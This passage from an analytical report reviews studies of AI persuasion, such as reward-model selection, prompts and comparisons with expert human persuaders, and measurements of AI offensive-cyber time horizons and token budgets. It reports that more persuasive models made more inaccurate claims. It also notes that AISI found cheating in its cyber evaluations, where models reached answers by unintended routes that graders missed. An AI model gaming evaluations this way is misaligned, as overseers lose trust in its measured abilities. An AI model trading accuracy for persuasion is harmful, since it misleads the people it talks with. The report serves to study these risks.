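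The steeper slope estimates the effect of a tenfold increase if nothing else changed, while the flatter one describes how persuasiveness has varied between released products, which could have differed in nearly any other way too. The 0.32 figure therefore suggests that compute alone is of very little use for predicting how persuasive the next product will be.

Hackenburg and colleagues based their forecast on the line fitted to all the models. Starting from 10.6 points for a frontier model of early 2025, they predicted a gain of 1.59 points (15%) from ten times the compute and 3.19 points (30%) from a hundred times. With the slope for developer-trained models, the central prediction for ten times the compute would be a gain of 0.3 points, and the data would be consistent with anything from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.9.

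The forecast also extends well beyond the range of compute in which post-training was held constant. A model with ten times Grok 3's estimated compute would use about 100 times as much compute as the largest Llama, the top of that range. The researchers mention that returns to scale may have been greater in earlier generations of models. Later trials have tested newer models, but without holding post-training constant.

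### Post-training, prompts and personalisation

Scale was one of several things that Hackenburg and colleagues varied, and the others help to put its effect in proportion.

| Change | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Ten times the compute, all models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Ten times the compute, developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |
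| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Reward model added to developers' models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

The 3.50-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is larger than the forecast gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. The researchers assume the two versions are equal in scale and attribute the difference to post-training. That assumption is reasonable, but OpenAI has not published either version's compute. An ordinary product update seems to have made the model more persuasive about British politics, presumably without OpenAI intending it.

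The researchers also post-trained models specifically to persuade, using two methods. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the second, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to serve as a reward model, which predicted how far a reply would change the other person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the one with the highest score.

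This worked well on open models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's score rose 51%, from 5.93 points to 8.97. It overtook the plain 405-billion-parameter version, which scored 7.64 points and had used 50 times as much pre-training compute, and it matched the August 2024 GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's press release *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concluded that fine-tuning can make even a tiny, easily obtained model as persuasive as the largest commercial systems.

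That understates what the result required. Fine-tuning the small model did little by itself. The gain came from drafting a dozen replies per turn and having a large proprietary model choose between them. We don't know whether a small reward model would do as well. If it would, a group that can't afford a frontier model could match the persuasive gain from several years of growth in scale, without the safeguards on commercial models.

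On developers' own models, the reward model added only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose between. A method that works on a weak model may therefore have much less effect on a strong one, and adding up the gains in the table would overstate what a developer could achieve.

The instructions given to the model also made a large difference. Each conversation was randomly assigned one of eight prompts, and the most effective told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some techniques that campaigners regard well did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. "Moral reframing", which ties a position to the listener's own values, scored 0.78 points lower, and "deep canvassing", which begins by drawing out the listener's views at length, scored 1.53 points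 lower. These techniques might work better when people use them than when language models do.

The gain from using a larger model can also depend on the prompt. GPT-4.5 beat the August 2024 GPT-4o by 5 points with the facts-and-evidence prompt (15.5 against 10.4), but by only 2 points with the other prompts. Post-training could explain part of that, since the two models differ in more than size. However, the forecast of 1.59 points per tenfold step averages over all eight prompts, and a campaign would use the best one, so the gain from scale might be greater than the forecast implies.

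Personalisation contributed least. The researchers gave the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in later experiments added details such as age, education and party. They also trained models and reward models on such data. Each method gained less than 1 point. Earlier experiments in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no clear difference between the effects of GPT-4 messages tailored to the reader and generic ones. The newer study was large enough to detect an effect of less than half a point. An effect that small might still matter across millions of voters, but it is far from the common fear that a model could find exactly the right message for each person.

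### Information density and accuracy

The prompts and post-training that increased persuasion also tended to increase the number of factual claims the model made. Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of checkable factual claims per conversation "information density". They used GPT-4o to identify these claims, 466,769 in all, and its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The March 2025 GPT-4o made 28 claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 9 under the other prompts.

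They estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested, and 75% among developers' models. The results were much the same when they replaced the count with participants' ratings of how much they had learned.

This is good evidence that information matters, but it does not show that the number of claims is what persuades people. The researchers randomly assigned prompts, not claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change a reply's tone, length and structure. Models that made more claims were also not always more persuasive. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, Grok 3 made 35 claims per conversation, more than any other model, and moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 claims and moved them by 15.5 points.

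Many of the claims were wrong. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50. The share above 50 fell as models became more persuasive. It was lower with the facts-and-evidence prompt than with other prompts, at 62% versus 78% for the March 2025 GPT-4o and 45% versus 73% for Grok 3. The reward model lowered accuracy by about 2 points on open models. The GPT-4o update that added 3.50 points of persuasion lowered the share of accurate claims by 12.5 points.

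Scale is an exception to this trade-off. Among the identically trained models, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Among the released models, larger ones were not reliably more accurate. In the second experiment, over 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, while the share for the much older GPT-3.5 was about 13 percentage points lower. If a tenfold increase in scale made the next model more accurate, its post-training could undo the improvement.

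Inaccurate claims do not seem to make models more persuasive. Across conditions, they did not detectably increase persuasion once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. The researchers also told the largest Llama to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. This test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the most likely explanation for the inaccurate claims is that a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of true ones.

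### All the levers together

To estimate how large an effect someone could achieve by combining all the methods, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict a conversation's effect from the choice of language model, post-training, prompt and personalisation. They then examined the actual effects of the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. They made each prediction from data that excluded that conversation, so that they would not select conversations just because their outcomes were lucky.

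These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, adding those 6.5 points through scale alone would take about four such increases, or ten thousand times the compute. The effect was 26.1 points among participants who initially disagreed with the position and so had more room to move. The model made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

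The estimate describes the best result the researchers got in early 2025, with paid participants who had agreed to a conversation. Other methods could exceed it. For instance, their reward model only chose between replies to the same prompt, and one that could also switch prompts might do better. Outside a survey, though, many people would not spend nine minutes discussing policy with a chatbot.

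### Conversation, messages and the month after

Conversation had one of the larger effects on persuasion. In the first experiment, talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message from it. For GPT-4.5, in the third experiment, the difference was 3.6 points. Earlier in 2025, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had reported that interactive exchanges were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues probably detected a difference mainly because their sample was much larger.

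Conversation's advantage over the written message had almost disappeared a month after the first experiment, when the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. The effect of conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, or 36% of its original size. On a second, broader set of issues, 42% remained. The effect of the written message had fallen from 6.1 points to 3.0.

Both effects were still present after a month, but the researchers followed up only on GPT-4o, so nobody knows whether the extra persuasion from a larger model fades faster or more slowly than the rest. If it fades at the same rate, the 1.59 points from a tenfold step would shrink to about 0.6 after a month.

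## Persuasion trials of recent models and expert humans

The 2025 conversation study forecast a gain of 1.59 points from a tenfold increase in compute over the frontier models of early 2025. Two research groups have since run large trials, mostly on models released from mid-2025 onwards. Developers haven't published how much compute these models used, so the trials can't test the forecast directly, but they help show whether newer models are more persuasive than the ones they replaced.

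### Seven models on two American policies

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 online participants. The first, in August 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. The second, in early November, used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 again. The models argued about raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition. In a typical conversation of seven turns, the participant wrote 68 words and the chatbot wrote more than 600.

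Participants gave their opinion on a five-point scale, and Chen and colleagues counted the share who supported the chatbot's side to any degree. An effect of 20 points therefore means that 20 more people in every 100 ended up on that side. Hackenburg's experiments measure average agreement instead, so their effect sizes are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues compared the chatbots with a campaign advertisement. On immigration, a 43-second video raised support by 13.5 points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, participants saw a blank page instead of the video because of a technical fault, so the researchers took the advertisement's effect from their own earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The estimates were 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots.

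The earlier experiment used Claude 3.5 and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. That may be right, but neither new experiment included an older model such as Claude 3.5. The chatbots also had up to 500 seconds of a participant's attention, more than ten times the length of the video. The difference in effect would matter to a campaign choosing between a chatbot and a video, but it doesn't show that the chatbot's arguments were better.

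### Older and newer models from the same developer

Claude had the largest effect and Grok the smallest in both experiments, with GPT and Gemini in between. In November the effects were 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4.

Those figures are averages over two prompts. Half the chatbots were told only to persuade, and the other half received the information prompt, which told them to use facts and evidence and had worked best in the 2025 conversation study. This time the information prompt gave no overall advantage, and its effect varied by model. In November it added about 3 points for Claude and Grok, took about 2 from Gemini, and cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. GPT-5 was therefore the most persuasive of the four models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt.

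To find out why, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Opinions changed most in conversations that urged the participant to do something, such as contact a representative, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain prompt. The use of sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion, which seems to conflict with the 2025 study's finding that information density was important. However, the chatbots chose their strategies during the conversation, so they may have suggested a call or a petition mainly to people who were already changing their minds.

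The August and November results are not directly comparable because the design changed. In August the chatbots always argued for the lower fees and against the higher wage, regardless of the participant's view. In November they argued against the participant's existing view. Grok 4 was nominally the same model both times, but its effect fell from 18.8 points to 12.0 on immigration and from 12.7 to 10.7 on the minimum wage. The table uses Grok 4 as a rough baseline and shows how many points ahead of it each developer's older and newer models were.

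| Developer and models | Plain prompt, August | Plain prompt, November | Information prompt, August | Information prompt, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 2.3 | 10.0 | −2.9 | −2.7 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 2.6 | −0.1 |

With the plain prompt, all three developers' newer models had a larger lead over Grok 4 than their older ones, but with the information prompt only Claude's lead grew. Based on the sample sizes, each change has a margin of error of roughly 5 points, which only GPT's gain of almost 8 points clearly exceeds. The comparison of Google's models also mixes two product lines, since Flash is its name for smaller, faster models.

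This comparison may be slightly inaccurate. It assumes that the change of design affected every model equally, but in November Claude's lead over Grok 4 was 9.3 points when the chatbots argued for the policies and 3.9 when they argued against them. The evidence here that newer models are more persuasive is therefore weak, and it depends on the prompt.

### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people instead of advertisements. Its four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The first three covered ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. Participants chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader and weren't told which. A control group chatted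 with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

To find good human persuaders, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the ten policy questions and got paid time to research them. Every group except the ordinary laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

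| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The best individual persuader, one of the coached debaters, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI average.

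The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, whose team had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. In the results first reported in June 2026, Claude increased the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 6.4 pence. A later version of the paper reports that Claude's effect was more than three times the canvassers'. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. Participants were giving from a small sum they had just received, so the result may not carry over to larger or regular donations.

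### AI at human length and speed

Elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To see how much of the AI's lead came from these differences in length and speed, Hackenburg and colleagues delayed some AI persuaders' replies by about 92 seconds each and aimed for an average length of 51 words. Models tend to miss a requested word count, so the researchers adjusted the requested length every day until the overall average was right.

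With the AI slowed down, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, but they also rated it as seeming more human. The conversations had about as many turns as before, so people leaving early did not cause the drop in its lead.

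The test changed length and delay together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The number of claims does not fully explain the result, because the coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI while making only four or five claims per conversation to its 12. Perhaps the debaters chose their facts better, or something besides facts helped them.

The experiment's rules also put the humans at somewhat of a disadvantage. To keep out AI-written text, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner with a file of prepared answers would be faster.

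The AI's advantage came from its writing speed, which hardly depends on a model's size. Even a small model writes far faster than a person can type. Message for message, the frontier models were about as good as some of the world's best debaters, but the experiment gives no sign that they were better. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the slowed-down AI only with debaters and with AI at full speed. A trial that put the same limits on an older and a newer model would show whether the quality of argument is improving.

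### Newer models against GPT-4o

The expert trials used six models: GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o was also in the 2025 study, so including it allows older and newer models to be compared within a single setting. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that the two Claude models were the strongest persuaders. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude.) Hackenburg and colleagues also describe Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer, and chose it for the donation experiment for that reason.

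At least two newer models, both from the same developer, beat GPT-4o. The ranking does not put GPT-5.4 clearly ahead of GPT-4o, even though OpenAI released several generations of models between them. One possible reason is that Hackenburg and colleagues gave every model in the policy experiments the information prompt, which had roughly halved GPT-5's effect in the trial by Chen and colleagues. If the prompt reduces GPT-5.4's effect similarly, the expert trials understate how persuasive it can be.

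The overall level of persuasion hasn't obviously risen either. Across the policy experiments, the AI persuaders moved people by about 13 points. In the 2025 study, models given the same kind of prompt moved people by between 10.4 points (the August 2024 GPT-4o) and 15.5 points (GPT-4.5). The two studies used different policy questions and control groups, so the comparison could hide a modest improvement, but probably not a doubling.

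These results can't be used to estimate the effect of scale, because the models differ in post-training as well as in their undisclosed compute. The margin of error is also nearly as large as the gain forecast from a tenfold increase in scale, at about 1.5 points either way for AI's lead over each group of human persuaders.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested how well ten recent models could persuade other models, rather than people. In one test, the persuader tried to change how the target would vote. Four of the ten were open models with publicly known sizes. Seed-OSS (36 billion parameters) succeeded 92% of the time, MiniMax-M2.1 (230 billion) 68%, GLM-4.7 (358 billion) 84%, and Kimi-K2 (1 trillion) 71%. The smallest of the four was the most successful in this test and in a second one, which measured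 changes of opinion.

Liu and colleagues conclude that persuasiveness depends on more than scale. They tested four models, each from a different developer, which is too few to support a much stronger conclusion. In earlier experiments on people, the laboratory found that more capable models were generally more persuasive.

### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

If speed and volume explain most of AI's lead, the next model may have little left to gain from them. The full-speed AI already replies in under a second, so faster replies would not be useful. At its average message length, it writes about 1,900 words in a conversation of six or seven turns. An adult reading around 240 words a minute would need eight minutes for that, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, including the time the participant spent typing.

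The same limit applies to the number of claims. Across the groups in the expert trials, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. Going from 12 claims to 37, about three times as many, came with a gain of 4.2 points. If the pattern continued, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims in one conversation, or eight a minute. Few people could follow that many claims, and even fewer would want to.

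People's willingness to change their minds may also limit persuasion, though the trials are less informative about this. AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 points among those who were initially fairly favourable, partly because the second group had less room to move. After talking with the AI, 48% of initial opponents became supporters, compared with 24 to 34% in the human groups. About half of the opponents were still unconverted, so the scale left room for a larger effect.

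The changes also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again, about ten months after the conversation for the first two experiments and about five months after it for the others. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect and the effect on donations were no longer detectable. A larger model might change opinions more at first and still have little effect by the time of an election.

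Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* argues against a ceiling. It says that models persuade through their range of knowledge and the speed with which they present it, and that they will become more persuasive because both keep improving. The claim about speed is hard to accept for the reasons above. Greater knowledge is more likely to help, because a model that knew more could pick the one fact that matters to a particular listener instead of offering 37. But the small gains from personalisation in the 2025 study suggest that models were not yet good at this, and the newer trials did not test it.

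A stronger objection is that every result here comes from conversations of a few minutes, mostly between strangers, whereas hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week. An effect that fades to 2 points after one conversation might build up over fifty, or it might level off once people have heard the main arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test repeated conversations.

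Voice and video could help either AI or human persuaders. A voice or a face may build trust that text cannot, although earlier research found that political videos are only slightly more persuasive than the same message in writing. Speech would also remove much of AI's advantage in producing more words. At a normal speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes two minutes. Expert debaters typed only about 34 words a minute in the trials but could speak about four times as fast.

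Even if one conversation can achieve only so much, a model can hold thousands at once. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers £140 an hour, and each could talk with only one person at a time. Campaigns differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive each message is, so reach may matter more for influence over a whole population. A campaign still has to get people to talk to its chatbot, and requiring proof of identity for accounts makes this harder.

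The evidence for a ceiling on persuasion is therefore fairly good for a single short text conversation, but much weaker for persuasion in general. Most ways of exceeding that ceiling depend more on how people use models and how cheap the models are to run than on whether the next one is trained with ten times the compute.

### Who still tests persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework listed persuasion, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, among the dangers the company tracked before releasing a model. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories and left it to other measures, such as its rules against using its products for political campaigning. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own safety framework that September.

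Much of the public evidence now comes from outside AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes persuasive capabilities as increasing. AISI also funded the expert trials, and several of the researchers work there. Chen and colleagues at Yale University funded their trials with a grant from Coefficient Giving.

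Trials with human participants are slow. The expert experiments took seven months, and developers had released newer models before the results appeared. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used models as the audience instead, which is much quicker, but the scores are harder to interpret. In its opinion-change test, all ten models succeeded at least 82% of the time, which leaves little room to detect improvement in newer models. The scores also depend heavily on which model is the target. When Liu and colleagues trained one target model to resist persuasion, persuaders moved it 62% less on average.

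## Cyber tasks timed against human experts

Hacking exercises are much quicker to run than persuasion trials because a program can check whether the model succeeded, so testers can give every new model the same tasks and plot the results by release date. AISI and a few independent researchers do this using METR's time-horizon measure.

### From a set of tasks to a doubling time

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes the method, which starts with a set of self-contained exercises where the model has to find a weakness in a target system and exploit it. AISI records how long a human expert needs for each exercise. It timed experts on over a third of the exercises and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. The longest exercise takes 12 hours.

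Each model then attempts the exercises using up to 2.5 million tokens per task, and AISI records how often it succeeds. AISI fits a curve to the results, as METR does for software, and finds the task length at which the success rate falls to 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length is 16 minutes. Its 50% horizon would be 64 minutes if each doubling of task length halved its odds of success.

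For each model that was the most capable of its time, AISI plots the horizon against the release date, then fits an exponential curve to get the doubling time. Like METR's trend, this one reflects everything that changed between releases, not only scale.

### Doubling times from AISI and Lyptus

In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling about every 8 months. It published the figure a month later in its trends report, which shows the 50% horizon rising from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI called 8 months an upper bound. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, but this was for the 80% horizon since late 2024.

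The main independent series began with a software engineer's side project. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks and found that task length horizons doubled about every five months. Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that this work led to Lyptus Research, a non-profit group in Australia.

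Lyptus then ran a larger study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus put the doubling time at 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The 50% horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* describes the two recent results as above both trend lines.

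| Series | Period | Reliability | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Since early 2023 | 50% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, long trend | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, recent trend | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

Much of the difference between AISI's two figures probably comes from their starting dates, rather than from a near-doubling of speed in three months. The February estimate begins when reasoning models appeared and leaves out the slower years before. In Lyptus's data, the same set of tasks gives 9.8 months or 5.7 months depending on where the trend starts. Progress does still seem to have sped up around 2024.

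The recent estimates agree fairly well. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks since late 2024. The estimates are not fully independent, because AISI and Lyptus both used METR's method and would share any flaw in it. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. No single model therefore accounts for the result, but an unusual set of tasks still could, because every model took the same ones.

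In May 2026, AISI reported that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were far above both of its trends. It didn't know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The Mythos Preview result came from a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which did better than the one AISI tested first. So cyber skill can rise noticeably between two versions of one model, without a tenfold step in training.

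### Near-perfect scores on the longest tasks

A fitted curve can locate the 80% point only if the model's success rate falls below 80% somewhere. AISI's set has six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. The data give almost no indication of where either model would begin to fail, so the upper error bars on their horizons are very large.

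Six tasks are also a small sample. A model that reliably solves 80% of hacking tasks of that length and always fails the rest would still have a 26% chance of solving all six that AISI chose. If it could solve only half, the chance would be 1.6%. Mythos Preview's perfect score is therefore good evidence that its 50% horizon exceeds eight hours, but much weaker evidence that its 80% horizon does.

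A test that is too easy can also hide real differences. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Only newer, harder tests showed that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. AISI has been building harder tests too, and on 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two models had solved the hardest simulated network AISI has made.

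Some successes may not be genuine. AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets the answer in a way the task's designers did not intend and graders miss it, the attempt counts as a success and lengthens the time horizon.

### Whose time counts as expert time

The human completion times are at least as unreliable, because AISI has only a few timed attempts by experts at its six longest tasks, and different experts could have been faster or slower.

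A model's measured time horizon can change roughly tenfold depending on which humans are used to time the tasks. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters put the best models of mid-2025 at about 6 minutes. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) estimated about an hour of a median participant's effort for the agents that entered a hacking competition in March of that year. More than 8,000 human teams had registered, and the best AI agent finished in the top 10%. For some of his tasks, Peters used the time of the first team to solve them in a competition, and he based many of his other estimates on those times. The first team to solve a task is much faster than a typical expert, so the task looks shorter. Peters later agreed that this could be a significant reason his horizons were so low. Peters (2025) also acknowledged in *Extending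 cyber task horizons* that his models got only one attempt at each task.

An error that changes every human time by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. If all the human times are ten times too short, every model's horizon is too, and the trend has the same slope. Errors that grow with task length do distort the doubling time. If the measured horizon rises from 15 minutes to 4 hours in 20 months, for example, it has doubled four times, or once every 5 months. But if experts overestimated the 4-hour tasks and they really take 2 hours, the horizon has doubled only three times, or once every 6.7 months. Since long tasks have the fewest timed attempts, an error like this could easily go unnoticed, and it could make the doubling time look either too short or too long.

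The time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. AISI points out that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

### Success rises with the logarithm of tokens

AISI deliberately set a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI could not calculate their horizons in May. But the limit makes the published horizons understate what the models can do.

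In their joint tests, published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular gave models far larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both also let the model condense its earlier work so that a long attempt would fit in its limited working memory. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 18 points for a tenfold increase in tokens.

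Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not solve those tasks.

Because the curve is logarithmic, each further gain costs more than the last, but an attempt under AISI's 50-million limit cost only $10 on average and never more than $60. That is very little for an attacker who needs only one success. The cost matters more to testers, who have to repeat many tasks many times.

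AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the token limit increases, this cost falls at first, because attempts that would have run out of tokens now succeed. Later it rises, because more of the money goes to attempts in which the model is stuck or has already made a fatal mistake.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this to ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 71 hacking exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at the limit, although a gain of one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens was enough to count as improving.

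Hacking seems to benefit unusually strongly from larger budgets. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual maximum budget and gained 0.3 points. Extra tokens made almost no difference on a medical test. AISI suspects that a larger budget helps most where the model can check its own work and recover from mistakes. A model can find out whether an exploit works by trying it. The testers also told models when they had succeeded, but an intruder in a real network would often know that anyway.

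### Ten times the tokens or ten times the training

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (mid-2026) explains why a low limit does most harm to long tasks. For each task, AISI looked at the cheapest successful attempt by any model and compared the tokens it used with the time a person needs. The relationship is a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, but a fixed token budget will generally cut off the longest tasks first.

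Three measurements show how the horizon changes as the budget increases. The last column gives the gain from a tenfold increase, calculated by assuming that the horizon grows as a power of the budget.

| Measurement | Token budget | Time horizon | Gain per tenfold increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex (50% reliability) | 2 million to 10 million | 3.1 to 10.5 hours | 5.7 times |
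| AISI, one recent frontier model (80%) | 2.5 million to 50 million | 40 minutes to 4 hours | 4.0 times |
| AISI, current frontier (80%) | 2.5 million to 50 million | 2 to 14 hours | 4.5 times |

At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, new models would take about nine to twelve months to produce gains of that size at a fixed budget. Someone who already has access to a model can get them today by paying for more tokens.

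The 14-hour figure is the least certain because it exceeds the longest task in the set AISI described in May and comes from a penalised fit. This method can return a finite horizon even when a model hardly ever fails, so the estimate depends partly on the penalty. The 2-hour figure seems low given that Mythos Preview, with the same 2.5 million tokens, had a perfect score on tasks of eight hours or more. It presumably describes the fitted trend rather than the best single model.

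Users can increase run-time compute tenfold without waiting for a developer to do a training run ten times larger. They can do this immediately and without expertise, but they pay for the extra compute on each task, whereas a developer pays for a training run once and it benefits every user on every task. On simulated company networks, AISI found that using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59%.

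More tokens can't fully replace a better model, however. In the tests by AISI and Irregular, older models gained less from the extra budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solve harder hacking tasks, succeed at them more consistently and use fewer tokens on the tasks they can solve. (The improvement isn't uniform. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.)

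Newer models make better use of a large token budget, so raising the budget also makes measured progress faster. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the doubling time were still 4.7 months at the lower budget, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher one. Lyptus's researchers also suspect they are underestimating the rate of progress.

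Comparing two models at equal token budgets gives the larger one more run-time compute. If a tenfold increase in training compute is split evenly between model size and training text, the new model is about 3.2 times as large and needs about 3.2 times as many operations to process each token. METR (2026) argues that measures of ability must account for extra spending where it brings high returns, and the returns on hacking tasks are clearly high enough for this to apply.

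### Open-weight models four to seven months behind

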